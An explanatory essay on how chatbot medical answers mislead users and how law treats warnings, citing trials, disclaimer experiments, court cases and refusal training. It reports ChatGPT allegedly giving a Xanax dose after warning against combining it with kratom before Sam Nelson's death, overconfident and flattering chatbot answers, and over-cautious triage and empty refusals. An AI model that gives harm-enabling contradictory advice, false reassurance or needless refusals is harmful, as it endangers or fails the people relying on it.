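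The researchers measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence scored between 75% and 78%, but people reading the ordinary explanations scored only 59% or 60%. The explanations therefore conveyed very little of the useful information about reliability contained in the models' internal confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by trusting the answers too much.

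In a second experiment, the answers varied in length and began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident in an answer when the phrase expressed certainty and less confident when it expressed doubt. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers looked only at answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's judgments were noticeably better. But the participants didn't choose more correct answers on the multiple-choice questions, presumably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply a better one. An expression of doubt would help the man on warfarin mainly if he then called a pharmacist.

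These were exam and trivia questions, and the models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are now old. Newer models are right much more often, so trusting them is more often justified, but they can still sound too sure. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, and the gap grew as the questions got harder. A chatbot that based its wording on this kind of stated confidence would be least reliable on hard questions, such as those about rare drugs.

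A friendly tone can also mislead. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed more with a warm version than with a neutral one. Participants could look up anything, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some checked regardless of the question and others never checked, depending mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots. A firm that counts on users to check answers would therefore be relying on a habit that many of them don't have.

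### Good answers and bad decisions

The most important evidence comes from a randomized Oxford experiment with 1,298 UK adults, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each participant worked through one or two scenarios using GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home.

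When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

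The transcripts show that information was lost both when users described their symptoms and when they chose among the models' suggestions. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms, and the user added more later in only 7 of those. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but users left roughly half of those suggestions out of their final answers. On average, a model offered 2.21 possible conditions, of which only 34% were correct, and users were not much better than chance at picking the right ones. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

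OpenAI replied that the tested model is no longer in use and that its current models are significantly better at health questions, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). That is very probably true, but the old models already named a relevant condition nearly every time when given the full scenario. Much of what needed improving was how they got the facts from the user and made the main point clear. Newer models may be better at this too, though the vomiting case shows that in July 2026 they could still miss the decisive question.

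No published trial appears to have repeated the Oxford experiment with the models of late 2026. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial by researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, enrolled 6,360 people to compare AI help with an ordinary internet search. It finished in July 2025, but its results don't seem to be out yet.

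Having one model play the patient while another gives advice is a poor substitute for such trials. When Bean and colleagues tried it, the simulated patients did better than the real ones, and their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to how real people did. A pharmacy that tested its chatbot only on simulated customers would learn little about how its real customers understand the answers.

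### Whose understanding counts in law

In defamation cases, courts usually consider what a reasonable reader would have understood. English courts settle on a single meaning even when they know that real readers differed. This rule is practical for a newspaper that prints the same text for everyone, but it can mean disregarding how a large group of readers understood the text. In *Ajinomoto v. Asda* (2010), a supermarket had labeled foods as containing "no hidden nasties" and no aspartame, an artificial sweetener. Some shoppers would conclude that aspartame was harmful, while others would see a product for people who preferred to avoid it. The Court of Appeal refused to apply the single-meaning rule to the sweetener manufacturer's claim for malicious falsehood because that would have meant disregarding one of these groups.

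A court can also assume that the reasonable reader knows some of what the real reader knew. A Georgia court did this in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) when it considered a reader in the position of the journalist who received the false answer. Nataly Tedone, a lawyer writing on the media-law blog Inforrm, notes that it may become harder to assume such a reader won't take a chatbot's output as fact, because people increasingly trust AI.

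Negligence law pays more attention to the actual recipient. Under section 311 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a person who carelessly gives false information can be liable for physical harm to someone who reasonably relied on it. The person can be careless in checking the information or in communicating it. The man on warfarin would have to show what he understood and that it was reasonable to act on it, so he couldn't recover if his interpretation was eccentric.

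What the firm knew about him matters too. In *Paris v. Stepney Borough Council* (1951), a garage worker who was blind in one eye lost the sight of the other when a chip of metal flew into it. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that his employer, who knew about his condition, had to take it into account when deciding whether to give him goggles, even if his workmates didn't need them.

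A third approach is to ask which **misreadings were foreseeable** among everyone likely to use the answer. US product liability law takes a similar approach to warnings. A British case, *Haley v. London Electricity Board* (1965), shows how this approach can protect a small minority. Workmen had placed a long-handled hammer across the pavement in front of their trench, which was enough warning for anyone who could see it. A blind man missed it with his stick, fell and became deaf. About 1 person in 500 was blind, and the House of Lords held that the board should have foreseen that a blind person might walk past.

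For an answer written for one person, the best starting point seems to be how a reasonable person in that user's position would understand it, given what the user knew and had told the chatbot. If the man typed "warfarin", "usually safe" was wrong, because the chatbot was answering someone on warfarin. If he didn't type it but his prescription was on file, the pharmacy should be in much the same position, since it could have known of his particular risk, as the employer in *Paris* knew of its worker's.

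If a user who takes warfarin asked a general chatbot about ibuprofen and never mentioned the warfarin, the developer had no way of knowing he took it. The court should then ask how many people with that question take blood thinners, and how hard it would have been for the chatbot to mention blood thinners or ask about them. A test based on the ordinary reader would miss the danger of combining the two drugs, because the ordinary reader doesn't take warfarin.

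### Why no wording works for everyone

A firm that foresees a misreading may not be able to prevent it without causing another. Suppose 10,000 people ask whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back, and 200 of them take a blood thinner. The other 9,800 could take ibuprofen safely. The numbers below are invented, but the kinds of mistake are realistic.

| Wording | On a blood thinner and take ibuprofen with it | Stop their blood thinner so they can take ibuprofen | Could take ibuprofen safely but avoid it |
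|---|---|---|---|
| "Usually safe in small doses." | 120 | 0 | 100 |
| "Can cause serious bleeding. Ask a pharmacist before taking any." | 30 | 5 | 3,000 |
| "Don't take it with a blood thinner such as warfarin. Otherwise usually safe in small doses." | 40 | 10 | 300 |

The general bleeding warning prevents most of the dangerous combinations, but it also deters 3,000 people who could have taken the painkiller safely. Some of them will just have a sore back for longer, but others may take too much of a different painkiller.

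The wording that names blood thinners deters far fewer people, but 40 of the 200 still take the combination, perhaps because they know their tablets only by a brand name. Another 10 understand that the two drugs don't mix but respond by stopping the blood thinner for a week, which puts them at risk of a clot or a stroke. The firm could add "and don't stop your blood thinner", but each addition makes the answer longer, and some people will stop reading before they reach it.

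The evidence on deterrence is less dramatic than these numbers but supports the same conclusion. *Words or numbers?*, a 2014 meta-analysis, pooled seven comparisons and found that describing side effects in words influenced hypothetical decisions about taking a medicine more than giving numbers did. Wording may even affect how people feel. In a placebo trial that Yang and colleagues review, 54.5% of people who read the standard negative description of side effects attributed symptoms to the tablet, compared with 39.2% of those who read a more positive description.

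Extra caution does not necessarily reach the people who need it. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health treated 51.6% of clear emergencies as less urgent than they were, and recommended too much care in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. Making every answer more cautious would reduce the first error but increase the second.

### What a court can fairly demand

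Since every wording will mislead somebody, a court can't fairly find a breach just because this man misunderstood. A fairer test is whether the firm tried to find out who would misunderstand and how badly they could get hurt. In the table, the warning that names blood thinners leaves 50 people in danger, compared with 120 for the original "usually safe" sentence, and deters only 200 more people. A firm that kept the original would struggle to justify doing so. Choosing between the two warnings is harder, and a court should probably accept either if the firm had good reasons.

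Drug regulators already have ways of testing whether people understand a text. Yang and colleagues describe one test in which each group of 20 consumers read a different version of a medicine leaflet. A version passed on a key point if at least 16 people in the group could find and understand it. The European Commission's design passed on only 3 of the 15 points, and an alternative passed on 8. The groups were small but large enough to reveal serious problems, and even a modest pharmacy chain could afford a test of that size.

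Courts should be wary of good average scores. In a US test of a label for an over-the-counter contraceptive pill, at least 95% of participants understood 10 of the 11 main points, but only 89% understood that women who had had a blood clot shouldn't take it. For those women, that was the most important point on the label. The choice of participants also matters. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2006 report in which 36% of US adults had basic or lower health literacy, so a test on the firm's own office staff would be a poor guide.

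A chatbot is harder to test than a leaflet because its text changes. According to HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*, when researchers entered each case several times, GPT-5 gave a mixture of correct and incorrect recommendations in 42% of cases. A firm can't test every sentence on real people in advance, but it can test typical answers to common and dangerous questions, and check whether the chatbot asks about other medicines before it approves a new one.

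The pharmacy could at least have asked twenty customers on blood thinners what "usually safe in small doses" meant to them. Good results from such a test wouldn't prove that the answers were safe. None of the studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed directly showed that clearer leaflets reduced medication errors or hospital stays.

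## Writing warnings that change what people do

Testing a warning on twenty customers can show the pharmacy whether it is clear, but someone who understands it may still take the tablets. Suppose the pharmacy is choosing between two notices. A general disclaimer under the chat window would read, "This assistant can make mistakes. Check important information." A specific warning at the top of the reply would read, "Don't take ibuprofen with your warfarin. Together they can cause serious bleeding. Ask our pharmacist which painkiller is safe for you, and don't stop the warfarin."

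| | General disclaimer | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|
| Placement | At the edge of the screen, apart from the answer | In the first lines of the answer |
| Timing | Always there, even before the user has asked anything | Just as the user is deciding what to take |
| Wording | The system is sometimes wrong | These two drugs can cause bleeding |
| Repetition | The same under every answer | Only when a risky combination comes up |
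| Action | "Check", with no hint of what or how | Leave the ibuprofen alone and ask a pharmacist |

The general disclaimer is much cheaper, since a designer can add it in an afternoon. It also covers errors that nobody at the pharmacy has thought of. The specific warning requires somebody to know about the danger beforehand and decide what will trigger the notice. Firms would have good reason to prefer the disclaimer if it changed what people did.

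### Experiments with general disclaimers

In October 2023, researchers in Germany asked 508 adults to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles. Everyone read the same conversation with a chatbot, but one group first saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be poor. The two groups rated the chatbot about equally trustworthy and its information about equally credible. The disclaimer lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity very slightly, by less than the researchers had decided in advance to consider meaningful.

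55% of participants failed a check on whether they remembered what they had read about the data sources. Excluding them made little difference, so inattention can't be the whole explanation. A bigger limitation is that the chatbot's information was correct and nobody had to act on it, so the experiment couldn't test whether a disclaimer protects someone from a false answer.

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) had 186 fourth-year medical students diagnose three fictional patients, choosing between two conditions each time. The students then read feedback, under ChatGPT's name, that argued for the other condition, and they could change their answer. Students who saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't see it.

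The paper's title somewhat overstates what its data show. The students gave ChatGPT's advice only about half the weight that people gave to advisers in earlier experiments of this kind, so there was little trust for the warning to reduce. The margin of error is also so wide that the warning could have more than halved or more than doubled the odds of a student changing the diagnosis. The researchers had made every case ambiguous on purpose, so following ChatGPT wasn't necessarily a mistake.

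A much larger experiment tested notices that stayed on the screen. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. One group saw no banner above the chat, and another saw only a notice that the chatbot was AI. A third group saw a banner warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth group saw the same warning with an extra sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

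The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two longer banners slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their sense that it was objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But compared with people who saw no banner, those who saw the longer ones were about as convinced that they had been in the right and no more willing to make amends. A small benefit is possible, since the margin of error for the strongest banner includes a reduction of 0.20 standard deviations in how right people felt.

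Flattery about one's own behavior may be harder to resist than a false statement about ibuprofen, so these results don't carry over directly to factual errors. But the banners had other faults that do seem relevant. Even the most detailed one was identical in every conversation and didn't suggest anything the user could do. It described the chatbot's general habit of flattery without pointing to the sentence that flattered the user.

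Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review 18 studies of how people respond to AI errors. They distinguish between whether users suspect an answer, check it, or rely on it, which researchers often conflate. Disclaimers are meant mostly to make users suspicious, while nearly all the studies measure reliance. General warnings are among the easiest measures to deploy, but the reviewers found their effects to be the weakest and most mixed.

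A permanent disclaimer had mixed effects in an experiment by Jessica Bo and colleagues, in which 400 people got AI advice on logic problems and numerical estimates. The disclaimer reduced reliance on wrong advice in some versions of the task, but it generally didn't help people both accept good advice and reject bad advice. Some participants also grew more confident after choosing badly.

### Why general suspicion helps so little

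Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 20 of them dangerously wrong, and a disclaimer makes users reject one answer in ten at random. They will reject about 2 wrong answers and 98 right ones. If the firm instead attaches specific warnings to 50 answers, including 15 of the wrong ones, and users heed 60% of the warnings, they will avoid 9 wrong answers and reject only 21 right ones. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much it matters which answers carry a warning.

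Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, psychologists at Paderborn University, tried asking people to be more suspicious of an AI's advice. The AI advised participants as they sorted geometric shapes into categories and judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The researchers made its advice worse as the experiment went on. According to TRR 318, the research center behind the study, telling participants to question every piece of advice didn't improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

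Even without the instruction, participants noticed the growing number of errors. They trusted the AI less as its advice got worse, and their trust never fully recovered when it improved. But someone looking at a picture has some way to tell that the advice is bad, while the man on warfarin has none until he starts to bleed, so he can't be expected to learn to distrust the advice in the same way.

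Blanchard and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers discredited AI as a source before people saw AI-generated misinformation. People's general trust in AI fell, but the false claims influenced them about as much as before. A user can therefore agree that chatbots make mistakes and still believe a particular answer.

Even much longer instruction doesn't make people immune to AI errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictional cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT, and about 70% used it. Physicians who were given ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors scored lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. But if doctors were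 still vulnerable after 20 hours of training, a one-line warning at the bottom of a screen is unlikely to help their patients much.

### Warnings about the answer itself

A chatbot can also express doubt inside an answer. In a 2024 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its replies began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Participants could also search the web. Yazan and colleagues recount that searching reduced blind agreement, but people with the AI were still less accurate overall than people without it.

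Researchers have tried other ways to mark doubtful answers besides the matched wording that Steyvers and colleagues tested. In a 2025 experiment that Blanchard and colleagues consider the cleanest on the subject, Kim and another team tested explanations, sources and inconsistencies. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Source links, and visible contradictions in a wrong explanation, were associated with less reliance on wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without helping people check it.

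Telling people where a system tends to fail also looks promising. In a 2023 experiment by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues, such descriptions helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. A pharmacy might write, "This assistant often misses interactions with blood thinners," which would give the man on warfarin a reason to doubt this particular answer. Blanchard and colleagues caution that the evidence for such targeted warnings is limited. None of the studies they reviewed compared a risky topic with a safe one, so nobody has shown that the topic itself makes people more careful.

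These methods can all miss a confident error. For well-known dangers, a cruder trigger is safer, such as the word "warfarin" in the question or in the customer's records. But the pharmacy must also remove the model's "yes", or the customer will have to choose between contradictory instructions.

The warning also has to give a useful instruction. "Check important information" seems too vague for a decision about medicines, because it leaves the method to the user, who may choose a poor one. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, consulting a second AI predicted more accurate answers, while an ordinary web search didn't. But participants chose whether and where to look, and the questions were trivia, so the result doesn't show that patients should get a second opinion from another chatbot.

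A pharmacist is a better source, but the pharmacy may be closed when the man's back hurts. The warning should therefore include a safe default, such as not taking the ibuprofen until he has spoken to a pharmacist or doctor. It should also cover when waiting would be unsafe. For example, if he has already taken the tablets and notices black stools, which can be a sign of stomach bleeding, he needs to see a doctor that night.

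### How medical disclaimers disappeared

Developers were dropping disclaimers from their models' answers while researchers were testing such warnings. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked each model 500 common medical questions three times and counted the answers that explicitly said the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. The share was 26.3% for the 2022 model and averaged 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models.

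The first figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it is an unreliable baseline. That model also used disclaimers oddly, putting them on 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of its answers about drug safety and interactions. Answers to questions like the one about ibuprofen and warfarin therefore almost never had disclaimers to begin with.

Sharma and colleagues also submitted X-rays, mammograms and skin photographs, and found that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their own results. One of their four 2025 models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type. A simple average across the four models would be about 10%. The decline is probably real but smaller than reported.

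MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, quoted in O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, suggests that companies competing for users may be removing disclaimers to win trust. Another possible reason is that developers became more confident as their models improved. Sharma and colleagues found that models that read images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers, which fits both explanations.

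One proposal would make disclaimers mandatory in every medical answer, with wording adapted to the seriousness of the case. Adapting the wording is the more useful part. Given the experiments, restoring "I am not a doctor" to every answer would probably change very little.

Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, counted disclaimers and also advice to see a professional, which Sharma and colleagues didn't count. They wrote 19 mental-health cases in the voices of a clinician, a caregiver and a patient, and collected 35,055 answers from 41 models. Only 11% of the answers contained a statement that the model was an AI, was not a doctor or was not qualified to give medical advice, though this rose to 21% when the question was about medication. But 85% of the answers advised consulting a professional.

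These figures don't mean that disclaimers have recovered since 2025, because the cases were all about mental health, where older models also used them most. Averages also hide large differences between models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus gave a disclaimer in 91% of its answers, while 21 of the 41 models did so in fewer than 2%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models almost never gave one, yet they advised nearly every patient and caregiver to see a professional. The 85% figure for such advice may also be too high, because it comes from an AI judge. In a sample that people also coded, the judge found the advice in 85% of answers and the people in 74%.

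The models were much more consistent about specific warnings. Benzodiazepines, sedatives such as Xanax, can cause dependence. Of 541 answers that mentioned one for general anxiety, 539 warned about dependence, set a time limit or explained that it was not a first choice. Both exceptions came from older models. Unlike "I'm not a doctor", these warnings identify a danger, so counting only disclaimers makes the answers look worse than they are. Flathers and colleagues didn't test whether patients act on the warnings.

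In the same study, the models advised professional help in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers but only 66% of answers to clinicians, and they inferred who was asking from how the message was written. A patient who has been ill for twenty years may write much like a clinician and so be less likely to be advised to seek professional help.

### Warning fatigue and obvious dangers

People stop noticing warnings that rarely apply to them. Hospitals have had this problem for decades with software that alerts staff to risky prescriptions. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. They were often right to do so, because many alerts didn't matter for the patient. But a doctor who is used to dismissing irrelevant alerts may also dismiss one that matters.

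A general disclaimer is among the easiest warnings to ignore, because it appears under a soup recipe as well as under advice on blood thinners. Specific warnings can also become easy to ignore if the trigger is too broad. If the pharmacy's chatbot warns the man about bleeding every time he asks about opening hours, he will soon stop reading the warnings. The warning should appear when he asks about a new medicine, and perhaps again if he returns to the subject a few weeks later.

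Some evaluators now treat too many disclaimers as a fault. *MIRA* (2026), a bilingual benchmark for medical answers, uses a five-point scale that runs from no disclaimers to disclaimers that dominate the answer. One brief disclaimer at the end counts as light hedging. A reminder that the chatbot is not a doctor can sensibly go there, but the warning about warfarin should not, because a man who has just read "yes" may stop reading before he reaches it.

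Courts in the United States generally don't require a manufacturer to warn about a danger that is obvious or widely known, such as the sharpness of a kitchen knife. One reason is that a label full of warnings about obvious dangers makes people less likely to notice the one they don't know about.

An AI company could argue that by 2026 everyone knows chatbots make mistakes, and it may well be right. In that case its general disclaimer gives people hardly any new information, which may be part of why it has so little effect. But the argument doesn't help with the man's injury. He needed to know that taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause bleeding, and he asked because this wasn't obvious to him.

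### When a warning is legally adequate

A failure-to-warn claim, like a negligence claim, depends roughly on whether a reasonable firm would have given a better warning. The jury usually decides, and the same five points tend to matter.

The first is whether the firm knew about the risk or should have known. This is easy to show for ibuprofen with warfarin, because every pharmacy database lists the interaction. A firm would have a good defense if researchers discovered the interaction only after the chatbot had answered.

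The warning must also make clear what could happen, how serious it is and how to avoid it. "May upset the stomach" is true of ibuprofen but wouldn't prepare anyone for a bleed that requires a hospital stay. A general disclaimer is even less informative because it doesn't mention bleeding, warfarin or ibuprofen. Whether it can still defeat a legal claim is a separate question that depends on how judges have treated such notices.

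A warning's prominence depends on its surroundings as well as its size. In *Maize v. Atlantic Refining Co.* (1945), a woman died after cleaning rugs with a fluid called Safety-Kleen, which gave off poisonous fumes. The can carried a caution about the fumes in small print and the product's name in large letters on all four sides. Pennsylvania's highest court upheld a verdict against the company, reasoning that a buyer who saw "Safety" everywhere would be less likely to look for a danger. Similarly, a reader who sees a chatbot's "yes" in the first line is less likely to look for a caution in the fifth.

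Courts consider who is likely to use a product. *Hubbard-Hall Chemical Co. v. Silverman* (1965) concerned two farm laborers with limited education and reading ability who died after working with a pesticide. The federal appeals court held that a jury could find the written label inadequate because it had no skull and crossbones or similar symbol, even though a federal agency had reviewed it. For a chatbot, the same reasoning would favor short sentences, the user's own language and brand names. Many people who take warfarin, for example, know it as Coumadin.

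Finally, the firm must not undo its own warning. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1973), California's Supreme Court accepted that a drug company's vigorous sales campaign could cancel out the printed warnings about its antibiotic. A pharmacy that advertised "medication answers you can trust" above a disclaimer would risk the same finding. Blanchard and colleagues similarly argue that marketing a tool as reliable can suppress the suspicion a disclaimer is meant to create. A chatbot can also contradict its own warning a few words later in the same reply.

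### What pharmacists must tell their customers

Courts have spent decades deciding how much pharmacists must warn customers, and many have been reluctant to require much. Their decisions suggest how they might treat a chatbot that gives advice about medicines. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug manufacturer can usually warn the prescribing doctor and leave the doctor to warn the patient. Courts have often excused pharmacists from warning patients on similar grounds, because they don't want pharmacists second-guessing every prescription.

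This reasoning doesn't fit the warfarin example well. The man didn't need a prescription for ibuprofen, so no doctor considered the combination before he took it, and the chatbot was his only adviser.

*Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2002) is the most useful of the pharmacy cases. Heidi Happel was allergic to aspirin and related painkillers, and the store's computer had her allergy on record. When she brought in a prescription for Toradol, one of those painkillers, the computer produced an alert. The pharmacist overrode it without telling her or calling her doctor, and she had an allergic reaction. The Illinois Supreme Court considered how foreseeable and likely the injury was, how burdensome a duty would be, and what would follow from imposing it. It held that a pharmacy with such information about a particular customer has a narrow duty to warn the customer or notify the doctor, and here a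 phone call would have been enough to meet it.

*Happel* is close to a direct precedent for the pharmacy's chatbot, at least in Illinois, because the chain has the man's prescription on file. The same duty could apply to a general chatbot if he had typed "warfarin". The duty wouldn't require the developer to investigate his medical history or keep records of everything he had asked.

For a chatbot, printing a warning takes even less effort than making a phone call. The main burdens are detecting when a warning is needed and the false alarms that follow if the detection is crude. In *Happel*, Wal-Mart's system had detected the danger, and the injury happened because a person dismissed the alert. A pharmacy that relied on the case to justify hundreds of extra alerts could make such dismissals more common.

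The Massachusetts case *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (2002) concerned an incomplete warning. CVS gave a customer a short list of side effects with his prescription for trazodone, an antidepressant. The list left out a serious one, which he then suffered. The state's highest court held that CVS had taken on a duty by providing the list, since a customer could reasonably believe it was complete. The court didn't require pharmacies to warn of every side effect. The verdict was about $357,000.

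On this reasoning, a partial warning can be worse for a firm than silence. That could encourage pharmacies to hand out nothing at all, but the rule makes sense for customers like the man on warfarin, who would take a list of other dangers as a sign that warfarin wasn't one. The firm can reduce the risk of this misreading by naming what it hasn't checked, for example "I haven't checked this against your other medicines."

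### The exchange before Sam Nelson's death

Sam Nelson was a 19-year-old psychology student at the University of California, Merced. His parents sued OpenAI in May 2026 over advice that they allege contributed to his death a year earlier. This account relies largely on chat logs that his mother, an attorney, reviewed, and the claims against OpenAI remain allegations.

At 12:21 a.m. on May 31, 2025, Nelson told ChatGPT that he had taken a large amount of kratom, a plant product with opioid-like effects, and asked whether Xanax would relieve his nausea. ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous. It then suggested a specific dose of Xanax, "only if symptoms feel intense", and offered to "help troubleshoot further", including with Benadryl, another sedating drug. Hours later, he died of central nervous system depression, a slowing of the brain that can stop breathing. He had Xanax,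 kratom and alcohol in his body. A toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, who reviewed the exchange, said he would never recommend any dose of such a sedative to someone using kratom.

If the logs are accurate, ChatGPT's warning met some of the legal criteria, because it was specific, appeared in the answer, and came at the moment of decision. *Happel* would support a duty to give it, since Nelson had supplied the crucial fact himself. A lawyer could cite it to show that ChatGPT had given a warning.

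Giving a dose undermined the warning because, like "small doses" in the ibuprofen answer, it implied that the danger lay in taking too much. Making the advice conditional on intense nausea made things worse, because that symptom, after so much kratom, could have been a sign that he needed medical help. If so, ChatGPT advised him to take the sedative in exactly the situation where he should have called an ambulance. Its offer to troubleshoot also implied that he and ChatGPT could manage the problem at home.

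*Cottam* supports the parents up to a point, since the reply gave partial information that could make Nelson feel safer than he was. But CVS had left out a danger, while ChatGPT named the danger before contradicting itself. *Maize* and *Stevens* seem closer, because in both cases the company's own words weakened a warning it had given. Flathers and colleagues designed their count with readers like Nelson in mind. If an answer both recommended and discouraged a treatment, they didn't count it as advising against the treatment, because someone skimming might notice only the recommendation.

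The parents also say that over eighteen months of conversations, ChatGPT went from refusing his drug questions to answering them in detail. An Indiana decision, *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (1994), could help them. It held that a pharmacist must stop refilling a prescription for a dangerous drug when the customer is using it up unreasonably fast. A chatbot that stores earlier conversations has some of the same information, though a developer could fairly reply that a pattern of questions is harder to interpret than a pattern of refills.

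A better reply would have begun with "Don't take Xanax" and given no dose. It would have told him to call Poison Control and not to stay alone, and to call 911 if he became very drowsy or his breathing slowed. Refusing to discuss drugs at all would also have withheld the dose, but it might have sent him to a worse source. His parents will still have to persuade a court that he would have followed the better reply.

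The contradiction should have been fairly easy to find in testing. A developer can search its model's replies for any that call a combination dangerous and then give an amount to take. Flathers and colleagues' results suggest that newer models can be more cautious about doses. When the models mentioned two antipsychotic drugs as options for obsessive-compulsive disorder, they gave a dose in 80 of 211 answers to clinicians but only 4 of 82 to patients and caregivers. Each answer was a reply to a single message, so a developer would also have to test whether the same caution lasts through months of conversation with one user to catch what allegedly happened to Nelson.

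## Refusing, abstaining or answering in part

Instead of attaching a warning to an answer, the pharmacy could have its chatbot withhold all or part of the answer, and it might do so for different reasons.

Suppose three customers write to the chatbot. The first asks how to get opioid painkillers without a prescription. The chatbot refuses because the subject is dangerous, regardless of how accurately it could answer. The second takes warfarin and asks whether she can safely drink a particular herbal tea. The chatbot abstains, saying it doesn't know, because it has no reliable information about the tea. The third is the man with the sore back. The chatbot answers in part, telling him not to take ibuprofen with his warfarin but leaving the choice of another painkiller to the pharmacist.

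People often call all of these refusals, which makes it hard to see what needs fixing. With better data on herbal teas, the chatbot would abstain less, but it would refuse the opioid question just as often. Abstention is the more direct precaution against erroneous output, because it depends on how likely the answer is to be false. A refusal prevents a false answer only if the error falls within a subject that the firm has already marked as dangerous.

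### How developers build refusals

The older method is refusal training, in which a developer sorts questions into those the model should answer and those it should decline, then trains the model on suitable replies. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper from OpenAI, argue that this method is brittle because it bases refusals on the wording of the question, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the answer will be. Many biology questions have a harmless general answer and a dangerous detailed one, so a developer who can only allow or refuse them will get some wrong.

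Developers also use classifiers, separate programs that sort text into categories such as safe and unsafe. According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a single refusal rate can combine refusals from three sources: a classifier that stops the question before or while the model replies, the model itself, and a filter that blocks the finished answer. The pharmacy rents its model and probably can't retrain it, but it could add its own classifier before or after the model.

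### Training a model to give the safe part

OpenAI's newer method, safe-completions, is used in GPT-5 and assesses the safety of the model's answer instead of the user's question. In the first stage of training, the model learns from examples to choose between a full answer, general guidance without the risky details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the second stage, automatic graders give each answer one score for safety and another for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and the model's reward is the two scores multiplied together.

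Because the helpfulness and safety scores are multiplied, a detailed but clearly unsafe answer with hypothetical scores of 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety would get a total of 0. A bare "I can't help with that" is perfectly safe but might score only 0.1 for helpfulness, for a total of 0.1. A safe outline that also suggests whom to ask might total 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model away from empty refusals as well as dangerous answers.

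Yuan and colleagues compared a safe-completion version and a refusal-trained version of the same model, which differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policies, rated 90% of the safe-completion answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained ones. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%. GPT-5 beat the older, refusal-trained o3 by similar margins, though those two models differ in many other ways. GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less harmful. On biology questions, 14.7% of them carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

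OpenAI was testing its own method, but a bigger limitation for factual errors is that the safety score measures whether an answer breaks a content policy on matters such as weapons, hate speech and private data. A false "yes" about ibuprofen breaks no such policy, so it could get full marks for safety, and perhaps for helpfulness too if the grader missed the error. A firm could adapt the method by giving false reassurance about medicines a safety score of zero, if its graders could recognize it.

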